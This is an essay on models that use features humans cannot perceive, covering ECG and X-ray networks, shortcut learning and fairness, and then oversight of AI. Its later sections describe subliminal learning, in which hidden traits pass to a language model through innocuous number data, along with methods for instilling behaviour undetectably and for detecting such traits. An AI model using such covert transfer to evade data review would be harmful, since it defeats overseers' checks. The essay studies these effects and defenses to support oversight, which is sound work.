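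In 2019, Attia and colleagues reported that a network could detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less from the ECG alone. They trained it on ECGs from 44,959 patients and tested it on 52,870 others, according to HealthDay (2019). Its AUC was 0.93, and it flagged 86.3% of the patients with the condition and cleared 85.7% of the rest. The labels came from echocardiograms, so they did not depend on anyone's reading of the ECG. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the patterns that such networks detect as largely unrecognisable to human readers.

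Even at this accuracy, most alarms are false. If 30 of 1,000 patients have a weak heart, the network will flag about 26 of them and about 139 of the other 970, so only about one in six flagged patients has the condition.

Some of the false alarms may have been early detections. Among patients with normal echocardiograms, those the network had flagged were four times as likely to develop a weak heart later (Medical Xpress, 2019). Paul Friedman, one of the researchers, presumes that the network picks up subtle electrical changes that occur before the muscle weakens. The network might instead have detected signs of something that damages the heart over time, such as high blood pressure. In either case, doctors would learn something about the patient that the echocardiogram did not show.

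The EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), tested whether doctors could use the predictions. It randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to see the network's results or to work as usual. The teams took ECGs from 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction (50% or less) in 2.1% of the patients whose teams saw the results and 1.6% of the others.

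The figures for flagged patients are more informative. Showing teams the result raised the share of these patients who had an echocardiogram from 38.1% to 49.6%, and the share with a new diagnosis from 14.5% to 19.5%. That is 11.5 more scans and 5 more diagnoses per 100 flagged patients, or about 43 diagnoses per 100 additional scans. Teams that worked as usual made about 38 diagnoses per 100 scans of flagged patients. If all the diagnoses came from scans, the patients whom doctors scanned only because of the network had weak hearts about as often as those whom doctors already had reason to suspect. Both rates are far above the 3% to 6% in the general population, which is hard to explain unless the pattern is related to the heart.

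Mayo Clinic developed the algorithm, funded the trial and has licensed the algorithm to a company, according to its *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*. But a separate group in Taiwan got a similar result with a different network. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomised 13,631 hospital patients whose doctors were not cardiologists. Over 30 days, alerts raised new diagnoses from 1.1% to 1.5%. Doctors who received alerts did not order more echocardiograms, but 34.2% of the flagged patients they scanned had a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% in the group without alerts.

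Neither trial showed that patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital. In Taiwan, 4.3% of patients in the alert group and 4.5% in the other group died within 30 days. The trial could hardly have found a difference, because even if every additional diagnosis had saved a life within the month, mortality would have fallen by only 0.4 percentage points, which is within the trial's margin of error. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* extends the EAGLE results over patients' lifetimes using a mathematical model rather than by following them.

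The evidence from new hospitals is good for a few models. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test of one approved device, which achieved an AUC of 0.919 on 13,960 patients from four US health systems. However, the device could not process 2,040 of the original 16,000 ECGs, and accounting for these lowered its sensitivity from 84.5% to 76.5%. At a heart centre in Leipzig, an existing model reached an AUC of 0.878 overall and 0.815 in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Another group tried to test 51 published models independently but could obtain only four. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* describes another model that did well on data from its own hospital but unevenly elsewhere.

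These results make it unlikely that the successful models depend on a quirk of one hospital's recorders. But they do not isolate the effect of the recorders, because the hospitals' patients also differed.

The network's predictions also have a plausible physical cause. Bollmann and colleagues report that Katsushika's group analysed a network's decisions and extracted six ECG signs that cardiologists recognise, including low voltage and delayed electrical activation of the main chamber. After studying these signs, cardiologists spotted weak hearts with 73.9% accuracy, up from 62.9%. As with the sex differences in retinal photographs, experts could learn part of what the network used. Nobody has yet traced the learned features to changes in heart tissue, such as scarring.

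### Knee pain that standard grading misses

Radiologists grade knee arthritis by signs such as a narrowed joint space and bony spurs, but these grades are only weakly related to how much a knee hurts. Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* that this may be because the grades leave out the features that best distinguish painful knees. Black patients also report more pain, on average, than other patients with the same grade. This difference might come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the grades do not measure.

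Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a network on knee X-rays to predict patients' reported pain rather than the radiologist's grade. A network that learns to reproduce the grade will also miss whatever the grade misses. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people with knee arthritis or a high risk of it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* gives the sample as 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation, with more than 36,000 observations in total.

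The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. For example, if Black patients reported 10 points more pain than other patients overall, that gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same predicted pain.

A network could make the racial gap in pain vanish from this calculation without using any information about knees. If it detected race from the X-ray and, from race alone, predicted more pain for every Black patient, then comparing patients with the same predicted pain would mean comparing patients of the same race. The 43% is therefore evidence about knees only to the extent that the network predicts pain among patients of the same race. The strictest comparison is between one patient's two knees, because the patient's race, clinic, X-ray machine and level of stress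 are the same for both. If the network can predict which of the two hurts more, it must be using something in the knee.

The pain network may plausibly be detecting damage to cartilage or the menisci, the pads that cushion the joint. Such damage can hurt, and these tissues hardly show on an ordinary X-ray. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference*, use X-rays in the same collection to infer such damage, as defined by magnetic resonance scans. This makes the explanation more credible but doesn't show that the pain network uses the same traces.

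*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the pain network as an unusual case of a model built to remedy a health disparity. Doctors consider the severity of arthritis when they decide whom to offer a knee replacement, so a better measure might change who gets one. But Pierson and colleagues analysed existing records, so they could not test whether patients do better when surgeons use the predictions.

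### Beer, beans and the same X-rays

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained a network on knee X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts the number of X-rays at over 25,000. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, which ZME Science reports as accuracies of 73% and 63%.

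The researchers insist that they did not uncover "a hidden truth about beans or beer", but also that their results are not due to chance. Other networks could identify the clinic, the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the patient's race from the X-rays. Healthcare in Europe reports that networks could also identify the year an X-ray was taken.

Suppose that two clinics each supply half of the patients, and that 30% of patients avoid beans at one clinic and 55% at the other. A network that recognises only the clinic can then rank patients by whether they avoid beans with an AUC of about 0.63, but it would do no better than guessing among the patients of a single clinic.

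Knee images may plausibly predict beer drinking, because men on average drink more beer than women and have larger knees. A network that estimated a patient's sex from the size of the bones would predict beer drinking better than chance, and probably at new hospitals too. Testing at new hospitals would therefore expose a network that relies on identifying the clinic, but probably not one that relies on sex. Detecting reliance on sex requires a comparison among men only.

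When Hill and colleagues tried to remove the traces of site and equipment, the predictions became barely less accurate. ZME Science reports that even after extensive processing to make the images more uniform, the network still found patterns people could not see. The traces overlap, so when a researcher removes one, the network can use another.

The pain network learned from the same collection, whose images reveal the clinic and the patient's race, and both could be related to reported pain. That doesn't refute the finding about pain, which has a plausible cause in the knee and considerable support from medical theory. But it means that an AUC or an explained share cannot by itself distinguish the two studies. An independent ground truth doesn't distinguish them either, because whether someone eats beans also doesn't depend on a radiologist's reading of the X-ray.

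### Race in an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from medical images. On three large collections of chest X-rays, from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, a standard network achieved an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. When the researchers tested each network on the two collections it had not been trained on, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. For chest CT scans, the AUC was 0.96 on data from the training collection and 0.87 and 0.90 on two other collections.

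Gichoya and colleagues then tried to explain the result. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks also predicted race well when the researchers used images from only one type of machine or one hospital location.

When the researchers filtered the images to keep only the fine detail, the pictures became so featureless that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays, yet networks trained on them still predicted race well. In most cases, networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the picture as from the whole. They even did better than chance on images of four by four pixels. An image that small can reflect how a technician framed and exposed the X-ray, though it can't show much anatomy.

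One control fits less well with the conclusion that the networks do not rely on proxies. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of 0.75 on the Boston collection, compared with 0.97 for the standard network. Balancing the data may have left fewer images for training, which would explain part of the drop.

There is also less evidence that doctors can't see race in these images than that networks can. Gichoya and colleagues refer to a widespread, mostly unspoken belief among radiologists that seeing race in them is nearly impossible, but their main experiments did not test it. The belief is probably right about images that don't look like X-rays. For ordinary X-rays, the experience with retinal photographs suggests testing doctors before and after training.

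### Settings, patients or anatomy

Restricting the data to one machine does not control for how people use it. A technician may X-ray one patient standing and another in bed, and chooses the field of view for each. If hospitals treat patients of different races in different departments or at different stages of illness, these choices will be related to race.

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) used two popular collections of chest X-rays and found that the technical settings for taking and processing an image influenced the networks' predictions of race. This influence partly reflected biases in the original clinical data. Correcting for it, with a method that did not use the patient's race, also reduced a known tendency of diagnostic networks to miss illness more often in some groups. Lotter does not claim that the settings fully explain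 the predictions.

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, even at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not hold up well at other institutions. The researchers conclude that the networks had estimated race from other characteristics that happen to differ between racial groups in large patient datasets. One would expect this pattern if age and sex change the heart but race does not. Cardiologists know that the heart's structure differs by age and sex, but their usual measurements hardly vary by race.

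The ultrasound result does not settle the question for X-rays, where the prediction carries over to other hospitals much better. The cue must be present at all the hospitals, but it need not be in the body, because American hospitals may share the habits that link race to camera settings, just as they share the social conditions that link race to illness. Gichoya and colleagues found no particular part of the body, band of frequencies or known difference in anatomy that explained the prediction, and nobody has yet established a physical cause. They define race as a social rather than biological category, and a single anatomical cause would be surprising.

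### From recognising race to using it

A program for diagnosing illness might recognise a patient's race and use it in its diagnoses. This is the concern, since hospitals can ask patients their race and don't need a program to guess it. Gichoya and colleagues write that such models "appear to make use of this capability", but their experiments tested only whether networks can recognise race. They base the claim that models use it on earlier studies of unequal performance.

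In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 diagnostic networks on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute of interest and the training method. They measured how much a network had encoded about race, sex or age by freezing it and fitting a simple classifier to its internal representation. They measured unfairness by comparing how often the network missed illness in different groups, such as Black and White patients.

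Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to be less fair. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of diagnosis and attribute that the researchers highlight. In some cases, the rate of missed illness differed by as much as 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Yang and colleagues concede that a network can encode an attribute without using it. A correlation across networks also can't rule out a common cause. For instance, a network that has learned less about the lungs might both encode more demographic information and have error rates that differ more between groups.

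Several training methods nearly closed the gaps on new X-rays from Boston without much loss of AUC. But the networks' probabilities then became less accurate for some groups than for others, and the gains in fairness often failed to carry over to other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

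Yang and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Stanford, where it wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women. A hospital that relied on the Stanford results would have expected almost no difference between men and women.

To find a better way of choosing a network, the researchers compared several criteria across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and demographic attribute. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than choosing the network that was fairest on its original data. A training method that actively removes that information did best of the methods they tried.

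The direction of these results is plausible, but their strength is uncertain, and the statistics make them look more certain than they are. Yang and colleagues report a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ for the comparison between criteria. With 42 results on each side, the test they used could not give a value below 10⁻²⁵, even if every result on one side were better than every result on the other. The reported value presumably comes from the 1,000 averages they calculated by resampling those results, and resampling more often would make it smaller. The 42 combinations also share diagnoses and hospitals, so they are not independent.

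*Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) provides further support. It reports that augmentation, or randomly altering the training images, made networks both fairer and worse at detecting race.

### Should a diagnostic model be blind to race?

Encoding race may be associated with unfairness, but *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that removing this encoding is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. When a network's internal representation has the same distribution in two groups, any rule that uses only the representation must flag the same share of each group, even if one group is sicker.

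Suppose a disease affects 200 of 1,000 old patients and 50 of 1,000 young ones. A network that is blind to age in this strict sense might flag 125 patients in each group. It would then miss at least 75 sick old patients and wrongly flag at least 75 healthy young ones, however good its other features were. A less strict version of blindness avoids this problem. It requires the network to miss the same share of sick patients in both groups and to wrongly flag the same share of healthy ones.

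Yang and colleagues accept part of the argument. Sex directly causes differences in breast cancer risk, so a model should rely on it to the extent that it affects the disease. They suggest that race affects the diseases in their study at most indirectly, for example through income, and this link may vary by place and over time.

The race pattern can therefore be reliable for predicting race but unreliable for predicting illness. It predicts race at hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, so it generalises to new sites for that task. But suppose an illness is twice as common among Black patients as among White patients at one hospital, because of poverty in the surrounding area, and equally common in both groups at another. A network that uses the pattern to predict the illness will make systematic errors at the second hospital, even though it recognises race just as well there. Under the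 failure definition, its diagnostic rule is a shortcut if the intended shift includes the second hospital.

Removing the pattern may be impossible in any case. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that any filter or mask could do it, since the information is everywhere in the image. Removing it from the networks' representations has been more successful, but still incomplete. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) studied networks that were trained on chest X-rays and then frozen, and used a method called LEACE to erase everything a linear classifier could use to identify the group. Nonlinear classifiers still recovered some of the information. Yang and colleagues also measured encoding with a linear classifier, so a network that appeared not to encode the group may still have done so.

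Larger models still make more errors for some groups than for others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a general-purpose chest X-ray model on 48 kinds of findings in images from another country. The rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of the 48, and by more than 20 points between adults under 40 and adults over 80 for 45 of them. Some of these gaps involve rare findings. The largest gap, 100 points, was for breathing tubes, which appeared in only 163 images across all ages.

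### Good and bad features that nobody sees

The table sets out how each case stands on the four checks.

| Prediction | New sites | Equipment and population | Benefit from acting on it | Physical cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak heart, from an ECG | Holds for several models, less well with an irregular rhythm | Tested only indirectly, through hospitals that differ in both | More diagnoses in two randomised trials, no proven effect on survival | Early electrical changes, some of which doctors can learn to see |
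| Knee pain, from an X-ray | Main result comes from a single collection | A serious concern, as the same images reveal clinic and race | Not tested by the original study | Damage to cartilage or menisci is plausible |
| Beer and beans, from an X-ray | Studied in a single collection | Fails, as the predictions depend on site and equipment | Nothing to act on | None for beans, perhaps sex or build for beer |
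| Race, from an X-ray | Holds at other US hospitals | Survives restriction to one machine, but settings explain part of it | None expected, and a risk of unequal care | None established |

All four predictions rely on patterns that clinicians do not ordinarily see. One has led to correct diagnoses that doctors would otherwise have missed, and another is worthless. Visible features also vary in value. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists networks that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a visible tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that relies on the drain will find patients who are already being treated and miss those who still need treatment. Rejecting every invisible feature would therefore exclude the ECG screen but not the drain detector.

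A bad feature is harder to find when people cannot see it. A radiologist who looks through a few dozen correctly classified X-rays will soon notice chest drains, but cannot see that a network has recognised the make of the X-ray machine. Measuring accuracy may not reveal the problem either. *Mask of Truth* covered different parts of medical images to see what networks relied on. The networks' scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but no sign of them for glaucoma, an eye disease, although other analyses in the study raised suspicions.

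*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the bean network's heatmaps spurious. Nobody took them seriously, because everyone knew that a knee can't show what a person eats. If Hill and colleagues had presented the same network as predicting something more plausible, such as the risk of a future fracture, an AUC of 0.63 and a heatmap over the joint might have passed for a modest discovery.

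## What human overseers can check when a model uses invisible features

A hospital that bought such a network to predict fractures could notice the problem in three ways. Staff could look through the X-rays and labels it was trained on, study the heatmaps that accompany its predictions, or wait to see which patients broke a bone. Human oversight of any model likewise consists largely of reviewing training data, reading explanations of decisions, and judging outputs. Invisible features can make even a careful review of data or explanations worthless, but judging outputs still works if someone can find out the right answer.

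### Training data that look harmless

As the permuted training set showed, people can look at every training picture without seeing what a network will learn from it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a related effect in language models, which write text by predicting one piece at a time. They called it subliminal learning. One model (the teacher) passes on a trait, such as a tendency to name owls as its favourite animal, to another model (the student) through data with no apparent connection to the trait.

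Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They used a system prompt to tell the teacher to love a certain animal and think about it all the time, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except such numbers and separators. They trained the student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without ever giving it the instruction. They then asked the student about its preferences in 50 different ways, 100 times each. When the animal was a wolf, the share of answers that mentioned it rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best setting with the model's usual system prompt. In a similar experiment by Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, the share of answers naming a cat rose from 8% to 42%.

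The filter rules out the simplest explanation, that a stray word about wolves slipped through, but numbers with a cultural meaning could still pass. A teacher told to love cats might write more nines, for instance, because cats are said to have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives this example and also reports that Cloud and colleagues tried two ways of finding the trait in the data. They asked language models to judge the numbers and gave models the numbers as examples in a prompt, but neither method identified the trait.

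In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how a teacher model can pass a preference to a student model through meaningless numbers. They found that instructing the teacher to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The vector for owls makes the teacher talk about owls, but it also slightly changes which random numbers the teacher writes. A student learns to imitate the changed numbers by acquiring a similar vector, which makes it talk about owls too. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait.

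### Why the starting model matters

A simplified calculation shows why the content of the data hardly matters if teacher and student start from the same model. Let *d* be the small change in the weights that turns the original model into the teacher. For a prompt *x*, let *φ*(*x*) list how strongly the model's output depends on each weight, so that the teacher's output differs from the original model's by *φ*(*x*) · *d*. A student that takes one small training step towards the teacher's output changes its weights by

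*η*(*φ*(*x*) · *d*) *φ*(*x*),

where *η* sets the size of the step. The part of this change that points along *d* is proportional to (*φ*(*x*) · *d*)², which is never negative. No prompt can therefore move the student away from the teacher, whether it concerns owls or random numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a single, sufficiently small step, according to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

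Suppose the student is a different network. Its output depends on its weights in another way, *ψ*(*x*), and a different change, *e*, would make it name owls. If we ignore any disagreement between the two original models, the step moves the student towards owls in proportion to (*φ*(*x*) · *d*)(*ψ*(*x*) · *e*). This product can be positive for one prompt and negative for the next, so the steps tend to cancel.

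Experiments show that the dependence is strong but not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia, a family of small language models with versions that differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They counted how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student, and measured the increase in those cases.

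| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the result in the last row is above chance, and Tang and colleagues conclude that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. In another set-up, where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, sharing a model gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and removing them sharply reduced the transfer, so part of that signal has an ordinary meaning.

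The number pattern is unlike a feature of the world because it contains information about one model's weights and mostly affects models with nearly the same weights. The permuted training set taught new networks something about real cats and deer, but nobody could learn anything about owls from the teacher's numbers. In Buckner's terms, the pattern is an artefact. Researchers can detect it by triangulation, because most of the effect disappears when they change the network.

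Hadley and Gultepe tested this interpretation by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the preference passed through learned associations, like the one between cats and nine, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. They do not claim that the preference passes only through accidental connections.

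In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's stated favourite animal without using a teacher model. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers, estimated how training on each number would affect the model's favourite, and then trained the model on the same lists while ignoring selected numbers. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model with different random starting values. A person inspecting the lists would find only random numbers.

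### What a data reviewer can still do

Reviewers can still catch wrong labels, private information or an imbalance between hospitals. To guard against subliminal learning, they would do better to ask which model produced the data and whether that model shares an ancestor with the one about to be trained. A statistical comparison with numbers from the original model might also help. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only each number's frequency. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while students from another model family, OLMo, acquired only 5% to 36%. A reviewer who compared frequencies might therefore notice an anomaly but would not know what it meant.

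Sometimes overseers have no teacher's text to review. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, which a judge model had scored. The judge's hidden preference passed to the student through the scores. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

Overseers can instead test the finished student, but knowing the teacher's trait isn't enough to choose the right test. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared 30 possible answers at a time. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's own, compared with the 96.7% expected if the teacher's trait had no advantage. For example, a teacher told to love emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Amjith and colleagues found that students of a teacher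 told to *hate* cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a teacher told to love cats.

The system prompt used in a test can also change the result. Nief and colleagues trained one wolf student with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with the default prompt of Qwen, the student's base model. They consider subliminal learning fragile, reporting that it disappears when researchers train all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues observed it under full training. Fragility makes accidental transfer less of a threat, but an overseer who tests with the wrong prompt could miss the transferred trait.

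Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights instead. They have one teacher produce several datasets for different tasks, train a separate copy of the original model on each, and record how the weights change. What the copies learn about the tasks should vary from dataset to dataset, while the trait should appear in all of them to about the same extent. If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* is the matrix that describes how the changes vary around it, their estimate of the trait points in the direction

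*S*⁻¹Δ̄.

Suppose changes along a skill direction average 10 with a variance of 25, changes along the trait direction average 1 with a variance of 0.01, and the two vary independently. The average change is ten times larger along the skill direction. Dividing each average by its variance gives 0.4 for the skill and 100 for the trait, so the resulting estimate points almost entirely along the trait direction. An overseer can then exaggerate the estimated direction in the model and read what it writes. In tests on animal preferences, models altered this way brought up the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

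The method always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also misses traits that vary a lot between datasets. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, since a trait that transfers so erratically would not show up reliably in the student. That is too optimistic for dangerous traits, because a model that misbehaves in only one setting can still do damage there.

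### Explanations that are faithful or meaningful

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model's decision depended on. Ilyas and colleagues infer from their experiments that if a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, a faithful explanation has to include those patterns, and people will not understand it. Explanation methods that favour tidy, human-looking results leave the patterns out, which hides part of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that nobody can produce explanations that are both faithful and meaningful without also attending to how the model is trained.

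Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, give an example of a faithful but meaningless explanation. They masked a picture pixel by pixel, each time removing the one that least reduced the network's confidence, to find a minimal set that still gave at least 99% confidence in the class. If a network recognises skin cancer by the ruler beside the mole, the remaining pixels should show the ruler, and a doctor would immediately see the problem. On CIFAR-10, the remaining pixels made up less than 5% of the picture on average, or about 50 scattered pixels out of 1,024. The researchers asked four people to classify 100 of these reduced pictures and concluded that the fragments contain nothing people can recognise.

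New networks trained only on such fragments lost little accuracy when tested on fragments of new pictures. Carter and colleagues infer that the fragments contain real statistical signals from the dataset. However, the original network determined which pixels to keep, so their positions may reveal its answer. If it tended to keep the left edge of frogs and the right edge of ships, a new network could learn to distinguish frogs from ships by the pixels' positions, without using their colours. The fragments were also largely specific to the network that produced them. One network classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8% on them, and networks of two other designs reached 29.2% and 27.5%.

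A network that can classify a picture from 5% of its pixels may still use the other 95% when it has them. The whole picture may contain many sets of pixels that are each enough for the decision, including some that a person would recognise. An overseer who learns that one set of 50 pixels is enough therefore still doesn't know how the network usually decides.

Explanation methods can introduce artefacts. For one network, the pixels selected by Carter and colleagues' procedure clustered along the bottom border of the pictures. They traced the cluster to how the procedure chose between equally unimportant pixels, but an overseer might have mistaken it for a property of the network or the data.

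An overseer can use an explanation without understanding the pixels it highlights. Wrong answers often rested on smaller sets of pixels than right ones, so the overseer could send cases with unusually small sets for a second opinion.

### The same formula for a loan and a picture

Some explanations state what would have changed the decision instead of what produced it. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because of an income of £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. This is called a counterfactual explanation. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that it has the same mathematical form as an adversarial example. In both cases, a computer looks for the input *x*′ that

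minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′,

where *x* is the original input, *d* is a measure of distance, *f* is the model and *y*′ is a different answer from the one it gave.

The number of inputs strongly affects how much each one must change to alter a decision. Suppose that a program adds and subtracts its inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and that a case falls 3,072 points short of the pass mark. If the inputs are three sums of money, the smallest change that reaches the pass mark, measured by Euclidean distance, is £1,024 on each, which the applicant can understand and perhaps act on. If the inputs are the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the smallest change is one brightness step on each, which nobody can see.

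Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, knew that these explanations resemble adversarial attacks. They suggested that a better distance measure, favouring large changes to a few inputs, would separate the two. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel often makes a network misclassify a picture. Anyone can see the change, but "it would be a ship if this pixel were yellow" explains nothing. Wachter and colleagues also argued that perturbed pictures are not possible states of the world, but Browne and Swift note that such pictures still fool networks after being printed and photographed.

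They attribute the difference to what the inputs mean to people. An applicant can check a reason based on income, dispute it or call it unfair, but can't do the same with a pixel value. Explaining an image classifier this way would require describing its internal features in human terms, for example by saying that it would have answered "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. By 2020, researchers had found some units like that, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. People can already compute such explanations, but whether they can translate or learn the model's concepts is a separate question.

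### When results arrive soon and cheaply

An overseer can check a model's outputs without knowing which features it used, so the check works whether or not humans can perceive those features. In the heart-trace trials, for example, doctors could check the network's outputs with an ultrasound scan without knowing what it had detected.

The cost of checking limits what an overseer can establish. If *n* randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model errs in fewer than one case in 100 therefore takes about 300 checks, which cost €30,000 at €100 each. Showing that it errs in fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks, which cost €3 million. The result applies only to the kinds of case in the sample.

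Checking an invisible cue against patient outcomes can take years, and that delay matters as much as the cost. Suppose a program predicts an illness that takes five years to appear, using an invisible cue that is right only half the time with an older scanner. If a hospital with that scanner sees 1,000 patients a year, it will have given 5,000 patients a prediction by the time the first results arrive, and about 2,500 of those predictions will be wrong. If the cue had been a visible shadow, a radiologist who knew the program relied on it might have noticed in the first week that it looked different on the older scanner.

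Overseers cannot always check a model's output against what happened, because some outcomes are never observed. A bank cannot observe whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it sees only one of its two kinds of mistake. Similarly, if doctors treat a flagged patient early and the illness never develops, a correct warning may look like a false alarm. Browne and Swift distinguish predictions, such as "this digit is a 6", from decisions about loans, jobs or bail, where they see no independent truth against which to judge the output. That goes a little too far, since a bank can check whether the borrowers it approved repaid.

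### Does oversight require seeing the feature?

The argument that humans cannot oversee a model that uses features they cannot perceive rests on three premises: the model relies on such features, overseeing it means checking what its decisions depend on, and checking this requires perceiving the features.

A model often relies only partly on features that overseers cannot perceive, and overseers sometimes learn to see them, as ophthalmologists did with sex differences in retinal photographs.

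People can check for a feature they cannot perceive, but they need a measurement that responds to it. Researchers used a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and Egan and colleagues recovered a preference for an animal from weights that nobody can read. However, people may not know which measurement to make, and a feature that nobody has thought to look for can remain undetected for years.

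Overseers need to know what a model's decision depends on for some purposes but not for others. A cardiologist who can order a scan for every flagged patient can manage without knowing, but a judge deciding on bail has to know, because the defendant is owed a reason and the outcome may never show whether the decision was right. The argument that overseers must know therefore holds only where nobody can check the results in time and nobody has a measurement that would reveal the feature.

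A common reply is that people have long relied on instruments they cannot check by eye. Nobody sees radiation, yet inspectors trust a Geiger counter. But instruments come with a theory of their errors. After each count, a Geiger counter is insensitive for a short time *τ*, so it reads too low when radiation is strong. In the simplest model, if it shows *m* counts per second, the true rate is

*m*/(1 − *mτ*).

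If *τ* is 0.0001 seconds, a reading of 1,000 counts per second means a true rate of about 1,111. The inspector knows when the counter errs, in which direction, and by how much, even in conditions where nobody has tested that particular counter. When a network relies on an unknown pattern, overseers usually know only its average error rate on data like the training data.

A record of a network's errors can show overseers where to trust it even if they don't know what it detects, just as people calibrated thermometers against melting ice and boiling water long before physicists agreed on what heat was. Cardiologists found, for example, that one model that reads electrocardiograms did worse in patients with an irregular rhythm. But such a record is only reliable within the range of conditions that people have tested. A theory is most useful outside that range. If a manufacturer changes the electrodes,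 for instance, an overseer who doesn't know what the network detects can only test it again.

### What European law asks of overseers

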